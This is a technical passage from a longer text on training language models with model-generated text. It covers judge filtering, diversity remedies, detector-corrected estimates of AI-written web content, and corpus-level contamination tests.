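A separate judge did better in the ten-round experiment by Guo and colleagues, in which unfiltered training first strengthened and then weakened the link between grammar and meaning. They compared training the next model on all 50,000 generated passages, on a random 70%, and on the 70% that the larger Llama 2 13B scored highest. The score depended on whether a reader could answer questions from the passage, whether its statements were consistent, and whether a summary preserved its meaning.

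For Llama 2 7B, the grammar score ended at 0.31 with no filter and 0.33 with the random filter, a difference well within chance. It ended at 0.48 when the judge selected the best 70% of the text, so the benefit came from the judge's choices and not from training on less text. The effect also appeared with a judge from a different model family, Flan-T5-XL, so it doesn't seem to depend on a Llama model favouring Llama text.

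The filtered text was not more human in every respect:

| Measure | Human text | Starting text | Round 10, no filter | Round 10, best 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link between grammar and meaning | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| Share of regular verb forms | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.87 | 0.71 |

The filter pushed the text past the human level on the first measure. On the second, it only slowed the drift from irregular forms such as "wrung" to regular ones such as "wringed". A filter protects only the qualities that affect its score, and the judge scored how well a passage communicated. Readers can still understand "wringed", so using it did not lower the score.

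### Selection as hidden preference training

Even selection by people changes what a model tends to generate. Users of the image generator Midjourney see four images per prompt and enlarge their favorite, and the public dataset JourneyDB contains only images that users enlarged. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) works out what happens when each new model trains on such choices.

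In their analysis, a user sees K samples and picks each with a probability proportional to exp(r), where r is how much the user likes it. If K is large, the next model's distribution is close to

pₜ₊₁(y) = pₜ(y) exp(r(y)) / Z

After t rounds, the starting distribution has been multiplied by exp(t × r(y)). The resulting distribution is the optimum for preference training with a KL penalty of β = 1/t, so each round weakens the penalty. The developer reaches it without computing a reward or showing the model a rejected sample.

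In an earlier example, preference training with β at 0.1 raised answer A from 60% to 92%. Ten rounds of selection from many candidates have exactly the same effect. Offering fewer candidates slows the change. Selecting from four raises A to 87%, and selecting from two raises it to 81%.

Ferbach and colleagues prove that, without real data, the loop eventually produces only samples with the highest reward. Each round's gain depends on how much the rewards vary, so selection has less effect as the samples become more alike. Mixing in real data keeps the model within a bounded distance of the real distribution, but the model still drifts towards what the selectors like.

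Samples with equal rewards keep their relative shares, which is an advantage of pass-or-fail tests. A unit test that passes every correct program leaves the mix of correct programs for a problem unchanged, while a reward model that ranks those programs gradually favours one kind. The test can still change the mix of problems. If a model solves one problem 90% of the time and another 10%, keeping every correct solution gives the easy problem nine times as many training examples. Keeping the same number of solutions per problem prevents this.

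The effect of a small difference in pass rates also grows with each round. Suppose a mathematics checker reads final answers correctly from 90% of short solutions but only 60% of long ones, and all the solutions are right. Each round multiplies the odds of a short solution by 1.5. A 60 to 40 split between short and long solutions becomes 69 to 31 after one round and 92 to 8 after five. If half of each round's data is human text with the original split, the share of short solutions settles at 68%. A developer who measures the two pass rates can correct the bias by discarding a random third of the accepted short solutions, which brings both rates to 60%.

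Experiments with images show the same growth. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), a generator trained repeatedly on selected images produced more and more aeroplanes, the class the selection rule favoured. People's tastes may change in response to what they see. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) extends the theory to this case. The training loop can then settle on a different outcome, and there is a risk that preferences will drift and diversity will be lost.

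### Asking for more variety

Prompting is the easiest way to restore variety. In 2025, the researchers who reported typicality bias proposed verbalized sampling, in which the prompt asks for several answers and a probability for each. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of asking for five jokes about coffee. The model might give the first joke a probability of 0.35 and the second 0.25, and software then picks one of the five at random, weighted by their probabilities.

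The method could work because the jokes already written are in the model's context, which makes it less likely to repeat one. It could also work because some models describe a distribution better than they sample from it, as in the earlier experiment where a model asked for random integers mostly returned 42. But the software can only draw jokes that are on the list, so if a model wrote the same five every time, with probabilities of 0.35, 0.25, 0.20, 0.12 and 0.08, the effective number of jokes across a thousand calls would be only about four.

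Measured gains over simpler prompts are mixed. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) tested requests for up to 100 answers to simple questions and measured coverage, the percentage of possible answers that appeared:

| Request | Llama 8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| All answers, requested in the prompt | 92.4 | 92.8 |
| The same, with probabilities | 93.8 | 87.2 |
| All answers, requested in the system prompt | 83.0 | 76.3 |
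| Original verbalized sampling system prompt | 89.3 | 77.6 |

Adding probabilities helped in three of the four comparisons, but the original verbalized sampling prompt did worse than a plain request for all the answers. The test measured only which answers appeared, so it can't show whether the stated probabilities match how often people give each answer.

Rewording the prompt can also increase variety. Schaeffer and colleagues chose five alternatives to "Write a metaphor about time" in advance and tested them on 15 models and 12 topics. One asked for an original metaphor without clichés, and another told the model to think of the metaphor most models would write and then choose a different one. The most effective alternative told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. It raised the average effective rank of a model's responses, roughly the number of independent directions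 in which their embeddings vary, from 17.4 to 28.9. It also produced the shortest responses, so longer text can't explain the increase.

The evidence for more varied ideas is weaker. When a language model labelled the main idea of each response, the effective number of ideas per topic rose from 3.3 to 4.0, but the increase was not statistically significant. The most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the responses the labelling model could classify, but the share it couldn't classify rose from 20% to between 39% and 45%. Some of those responses may contain new ideas, and others may just be obscure. The researchers didn't establish whether quality fell.

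These results bear on a claim in *Artificial Hivemind*. Because min-p sampling had barely helped, the paper concluded that restoring variety requires changes in training. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that human ratings collected by min-p's inventors show no gain in variety either, so its failure is little evidence about prompting. Their experiment shows that prompts can change scores on the measures used in the dispute, but not that prompts can reproduce human variety. An instruction to avoid the obvious answer may make that answer rarer in model responses than in human ones, so the two distributions would still differ.

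Stating the desired shares in the prompt works poorly when each response comes from a separate call, because the model has no access to its other responses. Jiang, Keleg and colleagues (2026) tested this for gender, race and sentiment in responses about occupations in *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning*. On average, all four models were less accurate when the prompt stated the shares than with an ordinary prompt.

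### Fine-tuning towards human shares

Training on enough human responses can correct a model's variety, whether it starts too low or too high. Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned the four models from their survey comparison on people's answers, with one person's answer to one question as each example. Three of the models had started with median collision ratios of 1.6 to 2.9. Beyond about 3,000 examples, the median ratio stayed within 10% of 1 for every model on every survey. The result also held for respondents whose answers the researchers had kept out of training.

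Fine-tuning on a small training set can worsen the ratio. On one US survey, the median ratio of Qwen3.5-2B rose from near 1 to 2.22 early in fine-tuning, then came back towards 1 as the training set grew. A developer with only a few hundred human answers should therefore compare the ratio before and after training, and keep the original model if the ratio has moved away from 1.

Training on human solutions to programming problems also moved the median ratios of all four models closer to 1, from between 0.74 and 1.64. The two Qwen models became less varied and the two Gemma models more varied. This is good evidence that SFT does not inherently reduce variety. However, a median can hide large errors on individual questions.

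If a developer already knows the right shares, training can target them directly. Jiang and colleagues (a different group from the one behind *Artificial Hivemind*) add a steering token to the start of each response, such as one for male and one for female. A KL loss makes the probability of each token match its target share, and a second loss trains the model to write text that fits the token. These are the average differences between target and actual shares when Qwen2.5 7B gave short answers:

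| Method | Equal shares of men and women (UK occupations) | Average over six targets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Target stated in the prompt | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| SFT on responses with the target shares | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| DPO | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Steering tokens | 0.05 | 0.09 |

A model that always gives the same gender scores an error of 0.50. Jiang and colleagues take this error as proof that preference training converges on a single best response. In theory, though, equal numbers of pairs favouring men and women should cancel out and leave the shares unchanged, so the failure may be due more to how the training ran.

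Steering tokens had little effect on general abilities. The Qwen model's score on school mathematics went from 81.4% to 81.1%, and its score on following instructions from 67.6% to 65.2%. But the method barely worked for gender in longer text. When the model wrote stories about a day in someone's working life, the error for equal gender shares stayed at 0.34, while the error for sentiment fell from 0.42 to 0.32.

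### Annotation-based training

Springer and colleagues separate the choice of what to write about from the skill of writing it. If z is a short description of a response's content, the probability of the response is

P(y | x) = Σ R(z | x) Q(y | x, z)

where R is the probability of choosing that content and Q is the probability of expressing it with that text. Ordinary SFT changes both. Their method keeps R from pretraining and lets SFT change only Q:

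1. Before pretraining, a language model adds labels to each chunk of the corpus, such as its topic, location and the people in it.
2. The new model learns to predict the labels as well as the text that follows them.
3. In SFT, each target response also has labels in front of it, but the loss ignores almost all of them. The model learns how to write from given labels and not which labels to choose.
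4. When the trained model answers a prompt, it first writes its own labels and then a response that follows them.

The largest model trained this way had 2.5 billion parameters. The settings, characters and other attributes of its stories had an average entropy of 8.30, compared with 6.88 after ordinary SFT and 8.56 for an ordinary base model, so the method prevented about 85% of the loss in entropy. When the researchers added labels only during SFT, or skipped them when generating, variety stayed close to the level of ordinary SFT.

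Accuracy on nine tests of knowledge and reasoning averaged 62.3%, compared with 62.4% after ordinary SFT. The stories were also more varied at the same judged quality. Quality is hard to assess, because the same model wrote the labels and judged the stories, and some of the published samples are barely coherent. One describes soaring crime and then "a sudden, alarming decline" in the medical field.

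As in the Olmo 3 study, the comparison is with a base model and not with people.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

The right remedy depends on which stage of training removed the variety:

| Remedy | Cause it fits | Human data | Main cost | Likely loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 without truncation | Sampling settings | None | None | More stray tokens, especially from weak models |
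| Rewording, or asking for a list | Model can write varied answers but favours one | None | Longer prompts or responses | Obscure text, unknown effect on quality |
| SFT on human responses | Too few authors, or imperfect fitting | About 3,000 survey answers, unknown for long text | Collecting responses | Existing abilities and safety |
| Steering tokens | Wrong shares of a trait the developer can name | Only the target shares | Examples of every trait, fine-tuning | Small, but little control over long text |
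| Annotation-based training | Narrow SFT targets | No new responses | Labelling a corpus and pretraining on it | About a point of accuracy at most, perhaps coherence |

The human data in the third row costs far more to collect for long text than for survey answers, which take seconds each. A set of 3,000 stories of 250 words, for example, comes to 750,000 words. Skobelev and colleagues did not test stories or anything similar. For stories, a developer could start with prompts and check the result against a smaller human sample. Annotation-based training is realistic only for developers who pretrain their own models.

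None of these remedies fixes a reward model that favours long or familiar text. If preference training reduced variety, the developer should first correct the reward or strengthen the KL penalty, since another round of the same training would remove the restored variety.

The final measurement of variety should also come after filtering, because a judge that selects the top tenth of a varied set of stories may keep only versions of the same story. It is safer to set a minimum standard, choose at random among the responses that meet it, and compare the collision ratio before and after filtering. If the ratio rises, the standard is excluding some kinds of response more than others, and reading a sample of the rejected text should show which.

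## Judging a web corpus that already contains model text

Model-written pages in a web crawl are usually unlabelled, so a developer has to estimate how common they are before deciding whether to filter them out. Published estimates range from 10% to 74%, largely because they measure different things.

### Correcting for detector errors

Most estimates rely on a detector, a program that scores each text for signs of machine writing. Let π be the true share of model text, s the share of model text that the detector catches (its sensitivity), and f the share of human text that it wrongly flags. The detector then flags a share

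r = sπ + f(1 − π)

Suppose a detector catches 90% of model text and wrongly flags 5% of human text. If models wrote 20% of the corpus, the detector flags 22% of it (18% model text plus 4% human text), which is close to the true share. If models wrote only 2%, it flags 6.7% (1.8% model text plus 4.9% human text), and people wrote 73% of the flagged texts.

Rearranging the formula gives the true share:

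π = (r − f) / (s − f)

The correction depends on accurate values for both error rates. If the detector flags 6.7% of the corpus and the developer assumes a false-positive rate of 3% when it is really 5%, the estimate rises from 2% to 4.3%. The same mistake has a much smaller relative effect when the detector flags 22%, raising the estimate from 20% to 21.8%.

We can measure f directly on text from before chatbots. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many pretraining sets draw on. They ran an open detector from the company Pangram on snapshots from 2019 to 2026 and treated almost every flag before 2022 as an error. They had set the threshold to flag 1% of human text in benchmarks, but the detector flagged 4.5% of the old English pages and 28.5% of the old pages that mixed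 English with another language. Pangram's commercial detector flagged only 2 of 20,100 old pages, so the open detector's flags on old pages were almost certainly mistakes.

Sensitivity is harder to measure because it requires web pages known to come from models, so the researchers used benchmarks instead. On these, the open detector caught about 73% of fully generated English text but only 36% of generated text in other languages. The 36% figure is based on text from 2023 models and covers only some of the languages on the web. If the detector actually catches 70% of non-English model text, their estimate for non-English pages would fall from 17% to about 9%.

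### What the published shares count

*The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) tested the longest paragraph in the earliest archived copy of each sampled page, so it measured new text. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center essay, sampled whatever English pages were online, including old ones.

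| Estimate | Pages counted | Share generated or edited by models | Corrected for detector errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English pages, mid-2025 | 35% | No |
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages, July 2026 | 10% | No |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release, July 2026 | 35% | No |
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages with at least 500 characters of main text, August 2026 | 24% | Yes |
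| Visokay and colleagues | The English-only pages among these | 33% | Yes |

Counting pages with any model text gives much higher figures. *DeGenTWeb* (2026) cites Ahrefs, a marketing software company, which found some AI content in 74% of new pages in 2025.

The 10% and 33% figures for English pages come from the same open detector, and correcting for its errors can't by itself explain the difference. Pew Research Center used a stricter threshold, which flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. At that false-positive rate, for the detector to flag only 10% of pages when 33% contain model text, it would have to miss about 72% of the pages with model text. Page length probably explains part of the gap. Only 58% of captured pages met the 500-character minimum for main text that Visokay and colleagues set. If the shorter pages contained no model text, 33% of the longer ones would be about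 19% of all pages, and the detector would have to miss only about half of the pages with model text.

The 35% figure for dated pages is also uncertain because only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date, and those pages are not a random sample.

The share of model text in a particular training set may differ from all of these figures. Visokay and colleagues found model text on 30% of .com pages but 6% of .edu and .gov pages. It was also about twice as common on pages of 300 words or more as on shorter ones, so its share of words may exceed its share of pages. Their count includes pages that a model edited, where the content may be entirely human. A developer should therefore apply the same correction to a sample of the final corpus, using old pages of the same types and languages to measure f.

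Filtering only partly solves the problem. If a developer discarded every English page that the open detector flagged, the share of model text would fall from 33% to about 12%, but the filter would also discard 4.5% of the human pages. On bilingual pages, it would discard more than a quarter of the human text.

### How the web differs from a closed loop

Old human pages remain available on the web, so a growing crawl is closer to accumulation than to replacement. The generated text also comes from many models, and people shape it by deciding what to ask for, editing the result and choosing what to publish.

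Much model text also starts from a human source, which can preserve variety. *AI-driven imitation can increase semantic diversity in news while omitting source information* (2025) found that, in simulated news collections, model-written articles stayed close to the article they rewrote but were less similar to the other human articles than those articles were to one another. But given the same agency text, the models left out more than twice as many of its named entities as journalists did.

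Dolezal and colleagues found that web pages with model text resembled one another more than human pages did, with an average similarity of 0.070 compared with 0.053. Both figures are close to zero because random pages have little in common. The difference could reflect subject matter. If shops and marketing sites use models more than other sites do, their pages would resemble one another whoever wrote them. The researchers found no significant link between the amount of model text and similarity of style.

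Developers also filter crawls before training, which can raise the share of model text. A common filter discards pages to which a reference model assigns low probability, and it tends to assign higher probability to generated text than to human text. If a filter keeps 60% of model-written pages and 30% of human-written ones, a model-written share of 24% rises to 39%.

### Models trained on one another's text

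In *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?*, Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026) tested what happens when several models contribute to a shared pool of training text. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3.2 1B on science questions and another on school mathematics, and both on the same books. In each of 15 further rounds, the two models generated text, and both trained on a mixture of this text and their original human data, with no new human text added.

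The table shows each model's loss on test questions, where lower is better, and the cosine similarity between the two models' outputs:

| Measure | Start | Original human data only | Half generated | All generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science model, science | 2.8 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| Mathematics model, mathematics | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| Science model, mathematics | 2.0 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
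| Mathematics model, science | 3.7 | 4.2 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Similarity on science prompts | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Similarity on mathematics prompts | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Similarity on book prompts | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.58 |

When half of the training text was generated, each model became much better at the other's subject and stayed about as good at its own. The generated text helped because it carried material from a dataset the other model had never seen. Models trained on nearly the same web pages gain less from one another's text.

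The models also became more alike, which isn't entirely harmful, since two models that learn the right answers will agree more often. Books have no right answer, so they are a better test of lost variety. Similarity on books rose to 0.64 when half the text was generated, but it also rose to 0.59 when none was, because both models kept training on the same books. Generated text may therefore account for only a small part of the increase. The losses followed a similar pattern for OPT-350M, for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, and when Vu and colleagues added a third model.

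### Adding generated text on purpose

Developers who deliberately add generated text can choose the source model, the prompts and the text's share of the training data. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) compared such choices in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*. They trained more than 1,000 models from scratch, with 100 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 200 billion tokens. An instruction-tuned Mistral model with 7 billion parameters produced the generated text by rewriting web pages, in clearer prose or as questions and answers, or by writing new textbook chapters from outlines. The researchers mixed each kind with ordinary web text and measured the trained models' loss on a varied collection of English text.

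These are the results for models with 1 billion parameters, compared with training on web text alone:

| Generated text | 33% of the mixture | 67% of the mixture | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten web pages | Better | Better, by a similar amount | No clear gain |
| New textbook chapters | Better after about 20 billion tokens | Worse | Much worse |

With larger training budgets, models trained on text that was one-third rewritten reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. The best share of rewritten text settled at around 30%. High shares worked less well for larger models, and text written by models with more than about 8 billion parameters wasn't necessarily better for training.

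The web text in this comparison was unfiltered, so part of the gain may come from cleaning up bad pages, which a good filter might do with less compute. The study also covers only one round, and its main measure is loss, not the variety of the models' own responses.

A crawl with 30% model text isn't necessarily at the ideal level. Kang and colleagues knew that their rewritten text came from real pages, but a developer using a crawl doesn't know whether a model polished a page or invented it from a one-line prompt. Invented pages are more like the textbook chapters, which did harm at a share of 67%.

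### Whether base models have absorbed assistant style

A base model trained on recent web pages could pick up the style of earlier assistants before any post-training, but there is little direct evidence of this. Milička and colleagues treat davinci-002, an early OpenAI base model, as relatively uncontaminated by model text. They can't rule out that newer base models such as Llama and Mistral were trained on model text, but the base version of Llama 3.1 405B stayed close to human style in their English test.

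That result says little about later models. Llama 3's training data ended in 2023, and by early 2024 only about 7% of .com pages contained model text, according to Visokay and colleagues. The test also gave each model 500 words of human writing to continue, which could hide what it had absorbed. Suppose models wrote a fifth of the training documents and the base model learned the corpus perfectly. A fifth of the texts it wrote from nothing would then be in assistant style. After an opening that is ten times as likely in a human document as in a model-written one, the share would be only

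0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 10) = 2.4%

A better test would be to have old and new base models write without a prompt, then run a detector on the results. Dolezal and colleagues found that version 3 of Pangram's commercial detector recognised text from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o but not from davinci-002 or another early base model, so it seems to detect assistant style rather than machine writing in general. If it flagged a new base model's text far more often than davinci-002's, the new model would probably have learned that style.

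There could still be a source other than web contamination. Developers may have added generated text during pretraining, or their filters may have favoured human pages that resemble assistant writing. People may also have started writing more like assistants. Bestvater and colleagues found that em dashes had become about twice as frequent on recently published pages since 2023, but we can't tell from such counts whether models wrote the text or people imitated them.

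To tell these causes apart, a developer could train small models on equal amounts of text from the same crawl, with no deliberate additions:

- **Unchanged:** a random sample of the filtered crawl.
- **Flagged pages removed:** other pages from the crawl take their place.
- **Matched removal:** the developer removes and replaces the same number of unflagged pages, with similar topics, lengths and types of site.
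- **Old pages only:** every page comes from a snapshot before 2022, passed through the same filter.

If removing the flagged pages weakens assistant style but matched removal does not, those pages are the likely source. Assistant style that remains in the second model but not in the fourth could come from model text the detector missed or from changes in how people write. If it also appears in the fourth, the filter is the most likely cause. Adding known amounts of generated text to the old pages would show how large an effect to expect.

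### Dates, records and watermarks

The most reliable evidence that people wrote a page is a copy from before assistants were available. Common Crawl has kept dated snapshots since 2008, so a developer can search them for the text of a newer page. A match shows that the text is old, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that the text is new, because each crawl covers only part of the web.

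For new pages, Dolezal and colleagues suggest cryptographic records of human origin. A digital signature can show who published a text and that nobody has altered it since, but the signer could still have pasted in a model's response. Developers can at least record each document's address, its crawl date and the filters it passed. For text they generated, they can also record the model, prompt and settings.

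A watermark is a statistical pattern added to text as a model generates it. In a simple version, a secret key divides the vocabulary in half at each position, and the software slightly favours one half. Suppose the favoured half supplies 60% of the tokens in watermarked text and 50% in human text, and a test flags any text where its share is at least 57.5%. On texts of 400 tokens, the test would catch about 85% of watermarked texts and wrongly flag about 0.1% of human ones. If an editor replaced half the tokens in the watermarked texts, the favoured half's share would fall to 55%, and the test would catch about 16% of them. The test also requires the key and cannot detect text from models without a watermark.

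### Testing a whole corpus

A developer may only need to know which parts of a corpus look unusual. Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, propose a score for a whole corpus or a section of it, based on three measurements:

1. How varied the vocabulary is.
2. How steeply word sequences fall in frequency from common to rare.
3. How much three small language models disagree about how probable each text is.

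The score is the distance between these measurements and their averages in clean human text, adjusted for how much each one normally varies and how they vary together. Computing it doesn't require access to the model that wrote the suspect text.

The test's false-positive rate depends on how the threshold is set. When the researchers used the same 15 clean documents to fit the averages and set the threshold, the test wrongly flagged 21% of clean legal, clinical and encyclopaedic samples, against a target of 5%. When they set the threshold on 100 separate documents, the rate was between 4% and 7% for all six types of text. For individual documents from four small models, the chance that a generated document scored higher than a human one ranged from 81% to 97%.

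These results are encouraging, but each detection test used only 12 human and 12 generated documents, and most of the "clean" specialist text came from templates. On deliberately repetitive text, vocabulary alone tracked the amount of contamination better than the combined score did. Vocabulary alone may do worse on text from stronger models, which can use more varied words than people do within a single document. The third measurement is also slow, taking roughly 155 to 294 days per billion tokens on one processor core.

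Removing too many of the highest-scoring sections can also delete useful text. In a small experiment where 70% of the text was generated, a model learned eight invented facts about equally well until the researchers had removed 75% of the sections, by which point they were deleting the documents that contained the facts. The generated text hadn't harmed learning, so the experiment can't show whether removing it helps. Myakala and colleagues' score is therefore better suited to choosing which sources to inspect than to deleting text automatically. Before discarding a large source, a developer can compare small models trained with and without it, as in the test for strong model collapse.
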